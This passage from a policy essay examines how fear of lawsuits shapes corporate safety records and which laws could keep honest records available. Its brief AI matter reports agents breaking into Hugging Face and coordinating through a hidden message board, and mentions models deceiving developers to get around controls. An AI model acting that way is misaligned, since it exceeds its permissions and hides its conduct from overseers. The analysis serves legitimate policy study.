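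In at least one case, a company facing a lawsuit stopped a line of research. Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's laboratory in 1984, while it was defending a suit by a New Jersey smoker. DeNoble had shown that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine. Ten years later, he told Congress that executives had worried about how his results would affect the company in court.

Tobacco is the best evidence that lawsuits can distort safety research, because the companies' lawyers wrote down their reasons. But it is an extreme case. The companies were also hiding the results from customers and Congress, so they might have suppressed some of them even if smokers couldn't sue. The lawyers' methods worked until the 1990s, when a leak and the Minnesota case made the files public.

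### Google's deleted chats

For about 15 years, Google automatically deleted one-to-one chats between employees after 24 hours unless someone turned on the setting that saved them. The company left this choice to employees even when they were under a litigation hold, and stopped the practice only in February 2023. Google also trained staff to "communicate with care". 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence...* describes instructions to put a lawyer in the "to" field of an email, mark the email as privileged and "ask the lawyer a question". Google defended its deletion policy as ordinary housekeeping and compared chats that employees didn't mean to keep to telephone calls.

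Three federal judges hearing competition cases criticized how Google handled evidence, but only one penalized it. James Donato, in California, found in March 2023 that the company "fell strikingly short" of its duty to preserve chats, according to Legal Dive. He let jurors presume that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and they found against it that December. Amit Mehta, in Washington, wrote in August 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid a paper trail. As ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* explains, he imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without presuming anything about the missing chats. He warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one". In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Edelman, a critic of the company, quotes the third judge, Leonie Brinkema of Virginia, on its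 "systematic disregard" of the rules. She did not punish Google either, because she had found enough other evidence against it.

Google lost all three cases despite deleting its chats. But Judges Mehta and Brinkema withheld sanctions because the surviving evidence was strong, which gives companies little reason to fear sanctions. If that evidence had been weak, the plaintiffs would have needed to prove that Google meant to deprive them of the missing evidence. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case failed to prove such intent when Tesla couldn't find its crash file. A company that erases messages before anyone is likely to sue doesn't risk these sanctions. The Google cases are strong evidence that a large technology company will organize its records with courts in mind. They concerned competition rather than safety, though, and people may write more or less freely about a dangerous product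 than about market share.

### What hospitals and police learned from being sued

Many doctors believe that fear of malpractice suits makes hospitals hide their mistakes. In *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (2005), Hyman and Silver called this the conventional wisdom and complained that its supporters never offered rigorous evidence for it. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz looked for such evidence using a survey of hospital staff who manage legal risk and patient safety, and 35 interviews.

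The interviewees agreed that hospitals used to be secretive. Until about 2001, the lawyers' advice after a mistake at the University of Michigan's hospitals was "Shut up." Michigan later became a model of openness. In the survey, 81 percent of those who answered the question said their hospital had a policy of apologizing to patients when its care had fallen short. A veterans' hospital in Kentucky had begun apologizing and offering compensation in 1987. Hospitals that adopted such policies reported fewer and cheaper lawsuits, although some scholars had expected more lawsuits.

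The hospitals also learned from being sued. Fewer than 5 percent of those surveyed said they rarely or never used information from lawsuits to improve safety. Patients' claims alerted hospitals to mistakes that staff had not reported, and depositions sometimes revealed details that internal reviews had missed. Earlier, the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied closed malpractice claim files, and other scholars credit its findings with making anesthesia much safer.

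Schwartz acknowledges that her evidence has limits. Only 413 people answered the survey, about 8 percent of those who received it, and those who ignored it may be more inclined to blame lawsuits. She surveyed administrators, not the doctors who decide whether to report a mistake. Rules also supported the hospitals' new openness. From 2001 their accrediting body required them to tell patients about bad outcomes, and many states keep a hospital's internal reviews of mistakes out of court. Her findings show that hospitals can become more open while patients can still sue, but not that they would have done so without these rules.

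Doctors' reporting is better evidence against the conventional wisdom. They report few of their mistakes, and Schwartz cites several studies suggesting that lawsuits are not the main reason. Doctors in specialties that are rarely sued report no more than others. Doctors in New Zealand, where patients get compensation without proving fault, underreport almost as much as American doctors. In a 2003 survey of all fifty states, reporting was about equally poor whether or not the state kept the reports confidential. One study of three hospitals known for their safety work found that voluntary reporting missed 90 percent of the incidents that harmed patients. Shame, habit and lack of time may explain much of the underreporting, and protecting doctors from lawsuits would not remove any of these causes.

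Police departments are a less encouraging example, because most don't systematically review the suits against them. Schwartz (2012), in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, studied a handful that did. These departments discovered misconduct that nobody had reported internally, and found the evidence from discovery more complete than their own investigations. To allow for the bias and slowness of lawsuits, they checked the lawsuit evidence against other information and brought in independent auditors. Schwartz's earlier article, *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, describes employees who sabotaged efforts to collect the data. Schwartz (2025) reports that departments still routinely ignore the information in their litigation files, and argues that courts should hold cities liable for ignoring it.

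Schwartz (2015) extends the argument to other organizations that use litigation to learn about themselves, but this answers a different question from Wagner's. A hospital that learns from its lawsuits learns about patients who know they were hurt, whereas people made ill by a chemical its maker never tested may not know the cause, and so may never sue.

### Why engineers keep writing

Avoiding written records also hurts the company. GM did not record the change to its ignition switch, and this misled its own investigators. If it had, it might have found the fault years earlier and settled fewer lawsuits. Even the trainers who presented the list of forbidden words told engineers that in a company of GM's size, writing was often the only way to communicate.

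Regulators require many records, and a company that can't produce its tests may struggle to defend itself. Teslas upload crash data because the company uses them to improve its software, and the same data later helped decide the Key Largo case. Companies are therefore more likely to leave opinions out of their records than measurements. GM's trainers wanted reports to give the length of a crack without the word "dangerous", and the lawyers in the Meta case wanted to remove researchers' conclusions about how vulnerable teenagers are. Engineers can still repair a part using the measurements. But a jury deciding on punitive damages needs to know whether anyone at the company recognized the danger, and an executive reading hundreds of reports needs to know which to act on first.

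### Habits at AI companies

AI developers test their models extensively before release and publish many of the results. The theoretical model above would predict this, since an AI system that nobody has used has not hurt anyone. Customers and some governments also expect such testing. Fear of lawsuits should have more effect on studies of harm that develops slowly among people already using a product, as it did at Meta.

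OpenAI has done at least one such study, a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people that it published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. Those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The Raines sued five months later. The first lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing its estimate in October 2025 of how many users talk about suicide. A fair test of Wagner's theory would be whether OpenAI runs and publishes a larger trial while defending dozens of such cases.

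The clearest case of lawyers editing AI research comes from Google. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had begun telling its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on sensitive topics, such as analyzing faces. Two months later Reuters reported on an email by Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote a paper on how language models can reveal personal information from their training data. Carlini wrote that Google's lawyers had made the team change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. The substitutions resemble GM's list. The paper was still published, and other researchers could repeat its experiments, which is rarely possible with the tests in a carmaker's internal report.

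At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever sent a disappearing email about Altman as a precaution against leaks, not lawsuits. In the dispute over the pirated books that OpenAI deleted, the company claimed privilege over discussions in an internal chat channel that included lawyers. Judge Wang found that most of the messages neither asked for legal advice nor contained any. The lawyers' presence did not protect those messages, just as the label "LEGAL_REVIEW" did not protect Meta's compliance entries.

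OpenAI also used contracts to discourage former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, people who left could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk. Such a contract generally can't stop a witness from answering a subpoena, but a plaintiff's lawyer has to know whom to subpoena. Alabama's demand that OpenAI name every employee who had raised a safety concern about its testing would identify such witnesses, but it might also make employees hesitate to put concerns in writing.

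None of these episodes shows a developer skipping a test for fear of being sued. To find out whether that happens, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask safety staff under oath which studies they proposed, who rejected those studies and why, and how long the company keeps staff messages.

### When the workers write everything down

AI agents now do much of the work that engineers used to do at these companies. Unlike an engineer, who can raise a concern in person, an agent works by producing text. Its instructions, the commands it runs and the results it gets back all pass through the developer's computers, usually along with some of its reasoning. If an agent running a safety test finds something alarming, its log will probably contain a timestamped description.

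A company can hardly avoid creating records when it runs AI agents, so if it doesn't want those records to be available in a lawsuit, it has to rely on other methods. The easiest is to delete the logs early. They are enormous, so the company has a respectable reason to erase them after a few weeks, which may be long before anyone connects an injury with a particular run. The company could also have its lawyers direct the tests of its agents and claim that the results are privileged.

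A company could give its AI agents a list of words to avoid, as GM did with its engineers. The list would take one line in the agents' instructions, and thousands of agents would follow it more consistently than people do. But the instructions would also be a record, and a plaintiff who obtained them could show a jury which words the company had banned.

Developers also have a strong reason to keep agent logs, because they need them to supervise the agents. OpenAI could hardly have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face without a record of what its agents did. A developer that deletes its logs quickly to frustrate plaintiffs also makes it harder for its own staff to notice that an agent has been misbehaving for weeks.

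## Which rules could protect both honest records and access to them?

A developer who needs agent logs may still not keep them for fear of having to hand them to a plaintiff. Lawmakers can change this incentive in several ways, some of which conflict. If an engineer's report can't be used in court, she has less reason to soften it, but a person injured by the product may lose the best evidence of what her company knew.

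### Records that the law requires

When the law requires a record, a company that fails to produce one breaks the law, whatever it expects to happen in court. Such rules can work. The 1984 review that Wagner cited found far more health data on drugs and pesticides, which companies must test, than on largely unregulated chemicals.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law, the New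 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses much of the same language. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, document them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

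| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summaries, where they would help to reduce the risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
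| What the developer must keep | Passages it blacked out of published documents, for five years | The same | Safety documentation, for at least ten years |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws require reports of only a narrow range of incidents. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" must generally involve a death, an injury, or harm from a risk large enough to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

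Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an official in California's emergency services office told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, considers it "far from clear" whether the state laws covered the breach. For example, the agents' hidden message board might count as deceiving the developer, but a lawyer would also have to show that it made a catastrophe more likely. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026).

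The EU code covers cyberattacks involving a model and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. It may not apply to a model that the developer has never released in Europe.

Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. A journalist therefore can't get the state's copy, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's copy in discovery because neither law makes the reports privileged. Both laws also preserve existing rights and remedies. In Europe, officials must keep what they receive confidential. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand a developer's internal documents but gives injured people no such right.

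The larger gap is in what developers must keep. The two states' five-year rule covers only the passages a company redacted from a published document, not raw test results, agent logs or rejected drafts. A developer could therefore publish a summary and erase the data behind it a few weeks later without breaking this rule.

Kierans and colleagues propose a much fuller record. Developers would document a model's intended abilities and risks before training it, any unexpected abilities they found along the way, and how they weighed the risks. For each major release they would write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Kierans and colleagues argue that these records would protect careful companies, because negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. They cite a 1932 decision in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying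 a working radio, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for ignoring voluntary federal guidelines, which call for a plan to halt a dangerous project.

This argument is convincing for a company with good results, but at a careless company the same documents would show a jury that managers had known of the danger. Kierans and colleagues draw their examples from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators demand the paperwork, so they don't show that companies would keep such records voluntarily.

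Critics of required records usually object that companies learn to fill them with bland text. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal procedures existed but people overlooked uncomfortable knowledge. One reply is to let outsiders compare the documents with what the company does. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI disputed the first accusation, which concerned its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and said the wording of its framework had been ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second accusation, that the company had not published risk assessments it had promised. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, so the group can do little more than publicize its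 findings.

A stronger response is to use independent auditors. California recently passed one law that sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announces recommendations for mandatory independent testing and broader incident reporting, which are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Nobody has measured what SB 53 has achieved so far. The state's first annual summary of incident reports, which will omit company names, is due in 2027.

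### Reports that stay out of court

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a program to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licenses. NASA has run the program since 1976. Its staff remove names from the reports and publish many of them in a database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and it waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

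NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the system. The system's effect on safety is harder to isolate. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent in the decade to 2008, according to a joint team of regulators and airlines, but better warning equipment and training also contributed.

This kind of protection usually covers the report but not the underlying facts. Federal law similarly keeps the NTSB's conclusions about crashes out of civil trials so that people will cooperate with the board, but lawyers can still use its factual reports and question its investigators about what they saw. A victim's family can therefore prove what the flight recorder showed, but must hire its own expert to testify about the cause.

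Congress tried to copy this approach for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports of mistakes to independent patient safety organizations, which analyze them for patterns. The reports are privileged, so patients' lawyers can't obtain them, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. The health department's inspector general found that by 2019 more than half of US hospitals worked with such an organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable.

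The evidence on patient harm is less encouraging. The inspector general found that 27 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, shortly before the law took full effect, and 25 percent in October 2018. These figures could miss some improvements, but they show no sign of a large one. They are consistent with the earlier finding that doctors report mistakes about equally poorly whether or not their state keeps the reports confidential.

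Patients' lawyers object that a hospital can hide evidence by putting it into the protected system. Courts have partly answered this objection by refusing to protect records that the hospital had to make anyway. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the 2005 law to withhold incident reports that the state required. Without a similar rule for AI, a developer could send its test results to a protected database and refuse to produce the originals.

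An AI version of NASA's program could collect reports of near misses from engineers at all the major labs and warn the other labs. Anonymity would be harder to provide because so few companies build the most capable models that readers could often guess which one a report described. Pilots report their own mistakes, but lab engineers would often be reporting a colleague's decision or their employer's policy, so they would need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator.

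### A privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have gone further and asked for a "self-critical analysis privilege" covering any honest internal review of their own conduct. The privilege dates from a 1970 malpractice case in which a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's death. The judge thought doctors would not criticize one another frankly if a plaintiff could use their words.

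Most courts have since refused to extend the privilege to companies. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously declined to create a similar privilege for universities' reviews of their professors. It considered the feared effect on candor speculative and thought Congress was better placed to weigh the competing interests. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, the Ninth Circuit ordered a cruise line to give an injured crew member the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The judges reasoned that companies already have good reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's routine red-teaming.

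Some airlines run their own confidential reporting programs, and trial judges have sometimes disagreed about whether the reports are privileged. A federal judge in Florida protected one airline's reports after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but a federal judge in Kentucky refused to protect another airline's after a 2006 crash in that state. A company therefore can't count on the privilege when it decides whether to run a test.

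Environmental law offers a better test. Oregon created a privilege in 1993 for companies that audit their own pollution, and about twenty other states followed. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies in those states audited themselves more often than companies elsewhere. The study was early and relied on companies' own accounts, but it does not support the claim that a privilege produces many new records.

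Supporters of a privilege can reply that the fear of disclosure is real, as the messages between Meta's researchers showed. In the testing model, a privilege removes the extra cost of having a record, so a company has more reason to test. But it also has less reason to act on a result it can keep secret. If the privilege had covered the engineer's memo about the space heater, the company could have ignored her warning, and the burned man might never have learned of it.

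Some of the state audit laws reduce this problem by withdrawing the privilege if a company does not promptly fix what it finds. A similar rule for AI might protect a red team's written opinions but leave the test data open. The protection could end if the developer released the model without fixing the fault. Federal evidence law already encourages repairs, since a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective.

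### Less liability in return for disclosure

Another approach is to protect companies from lawsuits if they disclose what they know. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed this in June 2025 in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill covers AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve their clients. A developer could avoid civil liability for errors if it published a description of the model and its design instructions, told professionals about known failures, and kept this information up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

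Professionals would get better information about the tools they choose, and they already answer to their clients for using tools well. The public would gain less, because most leading developers already publish descriptions of their models. An injured patient would have to sue the doctor, who knows little about how the developer tested the model. The patient's lawyer could still subpoena the developer as a witness, but would find it harder to get a broad search of its files. The bill would not affect the families suing over chatbots, because their relatives were not clients of a professional using one.

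Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed almost the opposite in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products, which would end the argument in San Francisco over whether ChatGPT is a service. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and it would invalidate contract terms that waive customers' rights. These changes would give more plaintiffs access to discovery. But the bill would not require companies to create records, and greater liability could make them more cautious about writing things down. Congress has not passed either bill.

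The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 shows how such a bargain can work. Congress passed it after the surge in suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. People who believe a childhood vaccine injured them must apply to a fund financed by a tax on each dose before suing the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. In return for protection from most suits, manufacturers must report injuries that follow vaccination. Doctors must report them too.

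This reporting system has detected at least one serious danger quickly. In July 1999, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants, US health officials suspended use of a rotavirus vaccine that had been on sale for less than a year. Its maker withdrew it that October. The injuries followed soon after vaccination and doctors recognized them easily, so the pattern was much easier to find than a small rise in suicides among millions of chatbot users would be.

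The bargain also closed off one source of evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars all suits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers improved their designs. Plaintiffs can no longer use discovery to find out which safer designs a vaccine maker considered and rejected.

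Kierans and colleagues recommend a liability cap for frontier AI developers, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Developers would qualify if a federal body certified that they met safety and documentation standards. An early draft of California's new law on independent assessors would have given certified developers a defense against some injury suits, but the governor's summary of the final law mentions no such protection. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. A cap would make more sense with a compensation fund, like the one for vaccine injuries, and a duty to open the full record after any accident.

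### Making missing evidence costly

Federal judges reserve their harshest sanctions for deliberate losses of electronic data, but Florida applies a stricter rule to hospitals. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a woman sued over a failed sterilization, and the surgeon's record of the operation was inadequate. The Florida Supreme Court held that if a hospital negligently fails to keep a record the law requires, and the patient can't prove her case without it, the hospital must prove that it was careful. The rule works because the law already required the hospital to keep the record.

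The EU will soon apply a related rule to nearly all products. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date.

Under Article 9 of the directive, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. According to the directive's preamble, this can mean creating a new document that compiles information the defendant already has. Such a document could help a claimant faced with millions of agent logs.

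Under Article 10, if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show bad faith, and the defendant can still try to prove that the product was safe.

Suppose the heater company sells a new heater in Germany in 2027, and one burns a woman in her home. She shows the court the scorched switch and two similar complaints from other customers, and asks for the endurance tests. If the court orders the company to hand over the tests and it complies, she can read the engineer's warning. If it refuses, the court presumes that the heater was defective, though the company could rebut this by proving, for example, that she had bypassed the switch.

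This presumption doesn't apply if the company never ran the tests, because it then has nothing to disclose. Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, or if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The burned woman could argue that her heater had obviously malfunctioned, though a flaw in an AI system will often be harder to see. A law requiring the endurance tests would also help her, because the company would be more likely to run them and she would have another argument if it didn't.

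Companies object that plausible claims are easy to make and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The limits in Article 9 reasonably address these concerns, and disclosure under it is much narrower than American discovery, with no routine depositions. Nobody can yet measure the effect, since the first cases under the directive will take years.

It is also uncertain how far the directive applies to AI. It covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could help families in chatbot cases. But its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company may argue that a chatbot's advice is only information. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The directive gives the evidence to the claimant, not to the public.

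### Secret settlements and whistleblowers

Two further kinds of rule can open records that already exist. A 1990 Florida law forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a public hazard and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The same year, Texas adopted a court rule that presumes court records are open and can also cover settlement agreements and discovery documents that concern public health or safety. If such rules had applied to all the Firestone cases, lawyers might have found it harder to keep the tire failures quiet, although no rule of this kind requires a lawyer to alert a regulator.

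Defense lawyers reply that companies pay more for secrecy, so banning it would reduce what victims receive and send more cases to trial. The law professor Scott Moss argued in 2007 that if the ban applies only to lawsuits, a company can settle before anyone sues, which leaves no public file. A rule that banned secrecy only about hazards would meet most of these objections, because the parties could still keep the settlement amount secret.

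Banning sealed settlements in court would have little direct effect. A 2004 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases, and in those cases the public could usually still read the complaint. Most settlements are never filed in court. To do more, a rule would have to cover private agreements and the return or destruction of discovery documents, as Florida's partly does.

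Whistleblowers can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt and tell lawyers and officials what to ask for. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

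The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer who worried that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal teenagers would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Any resulting deaths would not come from a single incident that harmed more than 50 people. New York dropped the whistleblower provisions from its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

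Paying whistleblowers may work better than only protecting them. In a 2010 study of large US corporate frauds, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41 percent of those in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in that people who report fraud against government programs can receive a share of the money recovered. Other differences may also contribute to the gap, and there may be no stolen money to share when an AI system is unsafe. Lawmakers could instead fund rewards from the penalties that developers owe for hiding incidents.

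### How the five approaches compare

The table shows scores for how well each approach creates records, opens them to the public and helps injured people win compensation. The scores are judgments, and for the newest laws they are based only on the text of the laws.

| Approach | Creating records | Public access | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records required by law | High, for whatever the law lists | Medium: the public gets mostly summaries | Medium: plaintiffs can seek the developer's copies |
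| Reports kept out of court | High in aviation, unclear in medicine | Medium: lessons without names | Neutral, if the underlying facts stay open |
| Privilege for self-criticism | Unproven | Low | Negative: plaintiffs lose evidence |
| Less liability in return for disclosure | Medium: depends on what companies must disclose | Medium | Negative, unless a fund pays victims |
| Making missing evidence costly | Medium: companies keep records but need not create them | Low: the evidence goes to the claimant | High |
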